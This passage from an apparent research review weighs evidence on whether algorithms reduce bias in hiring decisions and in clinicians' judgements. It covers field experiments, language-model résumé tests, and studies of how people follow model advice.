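Both models chose people whom the company was far more likely to hire, but the ordinary one cut the share of black and Hispanic interviewees by more than half. An employer that looked only at hiring rates would have picked the ordinary model, because its rate was five points higher than the exploring model's. The exploring model chose many more black and Hispanic applicants, who submitted 13% of all applications, for interviews. It used race, ethnicity and sex as inputs, which could cause legal trouble, but a version without them still chose more black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

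This was a simulation, so the models did not decide who got a real interview. Because of selective labels, the researchers had to estimate the models' hiring rates from similar applicants whom recruiters did interview. These estimates would be too high if recruiters had spotted weaknesses that the data did not record. To check for this, the researchers used the fact that the company assigned applicants at random to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. If the screeners had been good at judging people, the applicants who passed the strict ones should have done better in interviews, but they did not.

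The models predicted who would receive and accept an offer, so quality again means meeting the company's own standards. The researchers had performance ratings and promotion records for only a few employees. Among them, the models' scores appeared to correlate more strongly with better performance than the recruiters' preferences did.

The study does not list age among its variables. The bonus for uncertainty might help older applicants at a firm that has interviewed very few of them. It would help less at a firm that has interviewed many and unfairly rejected them, because the model's predictions about them would be wrong but have low uncertainty.

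### Interviews by an AI voice

In the largest field experiment, software conducted interviews and people still chose whom to hire. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment company filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Recruiters then judged every applicant on the interview and a standardised test. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring software, reports that 67,056 applications entered the experiment and the main comparison uses the 53,660 whose applicants were not offered a choice.

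The AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that about 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems and that recruiters took roughly twice as long to review them.

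Thirty days is a short test of whether someone suits a job, though it matters in work with high turnover. The headline results combine all applicants, so they do not show whether older people did better or worse with the AI interviewer. Older applicants might do worse if they are less used to talking to software, or better if they face prejudice from human interviewers.

Two other experiments suggest that AI interviews reveal things that résumés do not. *Better Together* (2025) advertised four real jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview. Recruiters who saw a report on the interview chose people with weaker résumé scores but stronger skills, according to the AI. That assessment comes from the tool being tested, so it is not independent evidence that the recruiters chose better people. Only 1,108 applicants completed the interview, and they may have wanted the job more than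 the others did.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* used a more independent measure by following applicants' later careers. An AI assessment predicted their success in finding work substantially better than recruiters' assessments did. But that success depended on other employers, who may also have been biased, and a tool that predicted their biased decisions would look accurate.

### How well language models recognise the better résumé

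The algorithms in the experiments by Cowgill and by Li, Raymond and Bergman each learned from one company's records. A general language model has no such training, so its ability to judge applicants needs a separate test. To create pairs of résumés in which one applicant was better qualified, Castleman and colleagues started with a résumé that met a job's stated requirements, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. Nine language models had to choose the better applicant or decline to choose.

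The table covers five of the models and gives the share of pairs in which each chose correctly. Each range covers two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini. The last column shows how many of each model's errors came from choosing the weaker applicant rather than refusing to choose.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart | Errors that favoured the weaker applicant |
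|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 65% |

The low scores exaggerate how often the models prefer the weaker applicant. Llama 3.3 70B found the better applicant in fewer than half of the closest pairs, but nearly all its errors were refusals to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 preferred the weaker applicant in only one or two pairs in a hundred. An employer that let the models abstain could pass the unclear cases to a person, but many employers will want a complete ranking, which forces the model to guess.

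Most of the models chose one of two equally qualified applicants in more than 10% of pairs that contained a clue to race or sex. When the models had to choose, they tended to pick white men least often, although GPT-5 treated the groups almost equally. The study did not test age.

Real hiring is also harder than this test. On real résumés from an internet forum, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. The study did not compare the models with people, so it cannot show whether recruiters would have done better. It also does not show who would perform well at work, because a longer list of qualifications is only part of what makes a good employee. All nine models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes on pairs like these.

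Anzenberg and colleagues say the results for the vendor Eightfold's own model show that employers need not choose between accuracy and fairness. Its selection rates varied less by race than those of the general language models, the best of which had a lowest impact ratio of 0.809. But the test used employers' past decisions as the correct answers, so it cannot show that the model chooses better than recruiters do.

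The field experiments did not test a corrected model, which is what the third premise is about. Cowgill's algorithm had no adjustment for fairness, and the AI interviewer was not a correction for a biased screen. The exploring model comes closest, but its results are simulated. The evidence supports a slightly different claim, that recruiters are poor enough at reading résumés for a model trained on a company's own records to beat them. A correction could keep most of that advantage, as exploration did in the simulation, though how much is lost will depend on the method and the data.

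### What people do with a model's advice

Employers often promise that a person will check the software's recommendations. How often that person disagrees with the software affects whether the check preserves the model's advantage and whether it protects applicants from the model's faults.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to assess applicants for 16 occupations with help from simulated AI models, some of which preferred applicants of a particular race. Participants followed the biased recommendations up to 90% of the time, according to Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Despite that headline, the paper's abstract doesn't identify the participants as recruiters, and they had less at stake than someone filling a real job.

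Professional screeners deferred to software too. In Cowgill's experiment, screeners who did not know the algorithm's choice agreed with it about 60% of the time. Those who knew it had chosen an applicant agreed 85% of the time, although nobody had told them how it worked or how accurate it was. Deference was sensible in this case, because screeners' ratings had some value by themselves but did not improve predictions of who would pass the interview once the algorithm's score was known.

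When recruiters follow a model's recommendations most of the time, the outcome depends mainly on the model. Suppose recruiters working alone would pass 40% of younger applicants and 34% of older ones, an impact ratio of 0.85. They are then given a model that recommends 40% of younger applicants and 20% of older ones. If they follow it for a random 90% of applications and use their own judgement for the rest, they will pass 40% of younger applicants and 21.4% of older ones. The ratio falls to 0.54, only slightly better than the model's own 0.50. With a model that recommends 40% of each group, the same recruiters would pass 39.4% of older applicants, which would remove almost all of the effect of their own bias.

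In a field experiment by Avery and colleagues, evaluators working without AI rated women lower than men, but the gap closed when evaluators could see the applicants' AI scores. Using AI also narrowed the gap between men's and women's application completion rates, apparently because women expected less bias from software. The researchers calculated that using the tool would reduce the employer's gender diversity only if it were substantially biased against women.

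Encouraging people to overrule a model is not a reliable safeguard either. Roy and colleagues cite research linking managers' decisions to overrule test-based recommendations with shorter stays among the people hired. Human review may still improve how applicants feel about a rejection. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes two studies in which applicants thought better of an organisation when a manager reviewed the AI's decision. An employer could gain this approval even if the manager nearly always agreed with the software, so it is poor evidence that the review works.

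The advantage may also fade over time. The model learns from the exceptions that inconsistent recruiters make by accident, and those exceptions end when it replaces the recruiters. When the firm retrains the model, the new records will contain few interviews with the kinds of people the old model rejected, so the firm may not notice if those people have become better candidates. Interviewing a few of them at random, or using a model that selects some applicants because its predictions about them are uncertain, would continue to provide that evidence. If one firm's model misjudges an applicant, similar models at other employers may do the same.

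### Model against recruiter, or both together

| Study | What the software did | What people did | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowgill | Chose whom to interview | Interviewed and made offers | Human screeners choosing whom to interview |
| Li, Raymond and Bergman | Chose whom to interview, in a simulation | Interviewed and made offers, in the past data | Recruiters' past choices |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Conducted interviews | Judged the interviews and made offers | Interviews by recruiters |
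| *Better Together* | Interviewed and wrote reports | Made a shortlist | Recruiters with résumés and résumé scores |

The evidence favours models over recruiters at one stage of hiring, choosing whom to interview. It comes from one field experiment and one simulation, both at large companies that hired for technical or professional jobs and had years of records. A small firm with a general-purpose chatbot cannot assume it would get the same results.

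For hiring as a whole, the evidence supports using software and people together rather than people alone, because people still made the later decisions in each of these studies. The combination works best when each contributes different information. An interviewer learns things about an applicant that are not in the résumé, but a screener who rereads a résumé after the model has scored it seems to add little. Asking recruiters to approve a model's recommendations is therefore the weakest form of human involvement, although it is probably the easiest for an employer to arrange.

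None of this shows that the optimists' conclusion holds for older applicants. Employers could test it by repeating Cowgill's experiment with a corrected model and a separate record of each applicant's age. They would need to interview a random sample of the older applicants on whom the model and the screeners disagreed, then compare how those applicants did in interviews and, if hired, at work.

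## Whether algorithms can reduce bias in clinicians' judgements

Researchers can judge doctors and algorithms by patients' later health, which is a better standard than anything available in hiring. A hospital often learns what happened to a patient whom a doctor sent home untested, because seriously ill people tend to come back, whereas an employer seldom finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

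### How clinicians' decisions differ between patients

In one large American study of people with knee arthritis or a high risk of it, black patients had 22% lower odds of knee surgery than other patients and more than twice the odds of taking opioids. Those figures don't measure doctors' bias, because some patients may have had milder disease, lacked good insurance or turned down an operation.

Experiments with invented patients rule out these explanations, much as correspondence audits do in hiring. In 1999 Schulman and colleagues showed 720 American doctors videos of actors who described chest pain from the same script. Newspapers misread the paper's odds ratios of 0.6 to mean that doctors were 40% less likely to refer women and black people for a heart test. The study did find bias, but it was smaller than reported and affected only black women, whom doctors referred 79% of the time,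 compared with about 91% for white men, black men and white women.

Doctors also have to decide how far to believe a patient who reports pain. In 2016 Hoffman and colleagues asked 222 white medical students and trainee doctors about false claims of biological differences between black and white people, such as that black people have thicker skin. About half thought at least one claim might be true. Those who accepted more of the claims tended to rate a black patient's pain lower than a white patient's and to recommend less suitable treatment.

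Age bias is harder to study, because older people are more ill on average and recover less well from surgery. Olenski and colleagues got around this in 2020 by comparing heart-attack patients admitted in the two weeks before their 80th birthday with those admitted in the two weeks after. Surgeons performed bypass operations on 7.0% of the first group and 5.3% of the second. A patient's heart changes little in a month, so the likely cause is that clinicians see 80 as much older than 79.

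### Training a model on patients' pain

Radiologists grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from 1957. Obermeyer writes in *Algorithms Can Fight Bias* that the original studies examined coal miners in Lancashire. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Researchers had often attributed this to stress or other causes outside the knee, in which case knee surgery would be less useful. The other possibility was that the scale did not capture some of the damage that causes pain.

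Emma Pierson, Obermeyer and three colleagues tested the second possibility in a 2021 study. They used knee X-rays from 4,172 Americans aged 45 to 79, who had scored the pain in each knee on a 100-point scale up to five times over four years. They trained a neural network on about two-thirds of the patients to predict each knee's pain score from the X-ray alone, then tested it on the other 1,295, 16% of whom were black.

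Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. To see how much of that gap a measure of severity explains, the researchers fitted the equation

pain = a + b × group + c × severity,

in which b is the gap that remains between patients whose knees look equally bad. With the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity, b was 9.7 points. With the network's score it was 6.1. The researchers repeated the calculation for patients with lower incomes and for those without a college degree.

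| Gap between groups | Pain gap (points) | Share explained by radiologists' grade | Share explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the share of the racial gap in pain explained by each measure are 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well, since the network explained 16% of the variation in pain between knees and the grade explained 10%.

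The choice of label made this result possible. A patient's pain can come from damage that the scale counts, from visible damage that it leaves out, or from causes that no X-ray shows. A network trained to match radiologists would learn to detect only the first kind, however many X-rays it was trained on. A network trained on pain could also learn to detect the second. Obermeyer calls this listening to the patient instead of learning from the radiologist. Pain was the main target, but the researchers kept some of the radiologists' knowledge by also training the network to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists had recorded.

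The network also explained more of the racial gap when its training data included black patients. When the researchers left all black patients out, it explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did. When they used training sets of the same size that included black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average. So the better label helped black patients even when the network had learned from none of them.

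### What the knee study leaves open

More than half of the racial gap remained after the researchers accounted for the network's score. Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) quotes one of them, Jure Leskovec, as concluding that "the pain is in the knee", which is therefore too strong.

There is also some doubt about the part that the network did explain. Dartmouth Health describes a later study in which models used knee X-rays from the same collection to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports moderate accuracy for beans, which is still far higher than it should be, because the condition of a knee doesn't show whether someone eats beans. The models had presumably found a shortcut, such as a clue to the clinic, the X-ray machine or the patient's background. A network that predicts pain could do the same, and its predictions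 would then be based on who the patient is instead of what is wrong with the knee.

The knee researchers checked for the most obvious shortcuts. Their network predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial and income group, so it was not simply recognising race. They also found no sign that it depended on one clinic. The network therefore probably detected some real damage. But the researchers could not say which features of the knee it used, so nobody can confirm that those features cause pain.

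The effect on treatment is even more speculative. Doctors consider both pain and the X-ray when they offer a knee replacement. In a simulation, the researchers counted a knee as eligible if it had severe pain and a severe grade, then replaced the grade with the network's score while keeping the total number of knees rated severe the same. The share of black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%. No surgeon used the score, and the study had no data on whether the newly eligible patients would have felt better after an operation. If the network had found damage that surgery doesn't repair, these patients would have taken the risks of surgery without benefiting.

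### Judging doctors when untested patients have no result

Emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. The definitive test, which involves passing an instrument into the arteries, is expensive and occasionally causes a stroke or kidney failure. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) examined these decisions in 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital. Doctors ordered a test after 2.9% of visits, and about 15% of the tests led to treatment with a stent or bypass surgery. The researchers trained a model to predict which tests would lead to treatment, using 16,405 facts the hospital had on record when the patient arrived.

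The model was not necessarily right when it disagreed with the doctors, because they had seen how ill the patients looked and most of its data came from before the visit. Its predictions implied 2,738 missed blockages among high-risk patients who went untested, which is hardly believable given that the doctors' tests had found only 266. When the researchers added the heart tracings that some patients had received on arrival, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients. This is the selective labels problem again, and ignoring it would have made the doctors look far worse than they were.

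Over-testing was the easier error to establish, because every tested patient has a result. Many tests of low-risk patients found nothing to treat. If a year of life is worth $150,000, a common benchmark in American health policy, 62% of the tests were not worth their cost.

The researchers looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. Among those the model put in its two highest-risk groups, which contained fewer than 1% of all untested patients, 8.3% had a serious heart problem or died. Clinical guidelines suggest considering a test when the 30-day risk of these outcomes exceeds 2%.

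Doctors seem to have often missed the risk, rather than recognising it and deciding that these patients were too frail for treatment. A doctor who suspects a heart attack will at least order a heart tracing, which is cheap and harmless. High-risk patients who had not received one still had an event rate of 4.3%.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing shifts. Some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others, and a patient's arrival time largely determined which team they saw. High-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year, a reduction of roughly a third. More testing had no detectable effect on patients as a whole. The shifts that tested least also tested fewer high-risk patients, so an order to test fewer people would not have fixed the problem.

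### Who was tested too much and too little

At the same predicted risk, doctors tested women 0.8 percentage points more often than men, and older patients more often than younger ones. They tested Hispanic patients 0.4 points less often than the comparison group and black patients 0.3 points less often, though the difference for black patients could be due to chance. These differences are not trivial compared with the overall testing rate of 2.9%. The results for women and older patients contradict the usual expectation that doctors neglect these groups.

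The result for women calls for some caution because the model's label defined a test as useful if it led to a stent or bypass, and women more often than men have heart attacks without a blockage that either can fix. Any bias in doctors' decisions about who gets a stent would also affect the model's risk estimates. The study excluded everyone aged 80 or over, so it provides no evidence about the oldest patients.

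Most of the doctors' errors had more to do with the patient's symptoms than with who the patient was. Patients who complained of chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others at equal risk, while doctors tended to overlook people whose risk showed only in old laboratory results and vital signs. A model with 49 variables predicted the doctors' choices best, but predicting test results took 224. An algorithm's main advantage here is that it can add up many weak clues. That would help any patient whose illness doesn't look typical, though the study did not measure how much each racial group would benefit.

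### Clinicians who see a model's advice

Doctors usually read a model's advice and then decide for themselves, so patients benefit only if doctors follow good advice and reject bad advice. Doctors are not very good at telling the two apart. In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked for diagnoses. Without a model's advice, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points with advice from an ordinary model and fell by 11.3 points with advice from deliberately biased models, one of which favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older.

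The harm was therefore about four times the benefit. If the same effects held for a model that gave biased advice about some patients and ordinary advice about the rest, clinicians would do better without it once more than about 20% of patients were in the biased group. A model with a serious fault affecting only older patients could still improve a hospital's average results while making those patients worse off.

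Explanations did little to protect against this in the same experiment, although that is one of their purposes. When the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, compared with 11.3 without the explanations, and the difference could be due to chance. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a test with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw highlighted images, but the further gain was not significant.

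Written reasoning may work better than highlighting where in an image a model found its evidence, because it gives doctors claims they can check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment with 101 radiologists, in which those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw only its answer or a list of five possible diagnoses. Checking takes time, however, and Mastrodicasa and van Assen (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for cardiac imaging is ready for widespread clinical use*, cite research in which people often accepted wrong suggestions without checking them, particularly when they were busy.

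The wording of advice can matter more than its explanation. In 2022 Adam and colleagues asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people how to respond to descriptions of mental-health emergencies. Without advice, race and religion made no difference to their decisions. When a biased language model recommended calling the police on black or Muslim men, they chose to do so more often. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased, apparently because the flag left them to work out what to do.

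### When help widens a gap

A model that is equally accurate for two groups of patients can still widen the gap in how accurately doctors diagnose them. In 2024 Groh and colleagues showed 364 images of skin disease to 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, who could each suggest up to four diagnoses. Without help, the dermatologists included the right diagnosis 38% of the time and the primary-care doctors 19%. Both groups were four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. The researchers then offered the doctors suggestions from a model that worked about equally well on light and dark skin. Accuracy rose by more than a third in both groups of doctors, but the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin widened among the primary-care doctors.

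Suppose doctors get 20% of diagnoses right on light skin and 16% on dark skin, and a model gets 50% right on both. The doctors never accept its wrong answers. When it correctly diagnoses a case they would have missed, they accept its answer half the time on light skin but only a third of the time on dark skin, where they are less sure what the disease should look like. Their accuracy rises to 40% on light skin and 30% on dark skin, so the gap grows from four points to ten even though diagnoses improve for both groups. Retraining the model would not help much, but teaching the doctors to recognise disease on dark skin might.

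In *ChatGPT Influence on Medical Decision-Making, Bias, and Equity*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2023) showed 50 American doctors a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a black woman. The doctors answered questions about risk and treatment, read advice from GPT-4 and answered again. Their accuracy improved, and the advice did not introduce or worsen bias by race or sex. But 50 doctors are too few to rule out a modest difference, and because the two patients differed in both race and sex, opposite biases could have cancelled out.

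### Better predictions, better decisions or better health

Trials with real patients could provide stronger evidence on whether algorithms reduce bias, but few report the necessary data. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 41 randomised trials of machine learning in medicine, of which only 7% gave details of the models' errors. Only 11 of the 41 stated the participants' race or ethnicity. Trials would also have to report results separately for each group, which requires many more patients.

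The evidence on age is somewhat better, at least in cancer screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method of two radiologists. In results published in 2026, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the advantage was consistent across age groups. Slightly fewer women in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial did not collect data on race or ethnicity.

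There is a strong case that algorithms can improve predictions, but a weaker one that they improve clinicians' decisions. An algorithm trained on a well-chosen label can find illness or damage that doctors' usual measures miss, and in the knee study this most helped the patients whom the usual measure had served worst. Clinicians generally become more accurate with a good model, but the benefit can be uneven, and a biased model lowers their accuracy more than a good one raises it.

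There is little evidence that giving clinicians an algorithm improves patients' health. The heart study found the lower death rate in shifts that happened to test more people, and no doctor there saw the model's predictions. None of these studies shows that giving clinicians an algorithm narrowed a gap in health between racial or age groups. To test this, a hospital could show a model's predictions to a random half of its doctors and follow all their patients, tested and untested, with enough black, Hispanic and very old patients to report each group separately. Doctors might welcome the result, since 81% of respondents in the survey by Ratnaparkhi and colleagues said that proof of success in clinical practice would encourage them to use AI.
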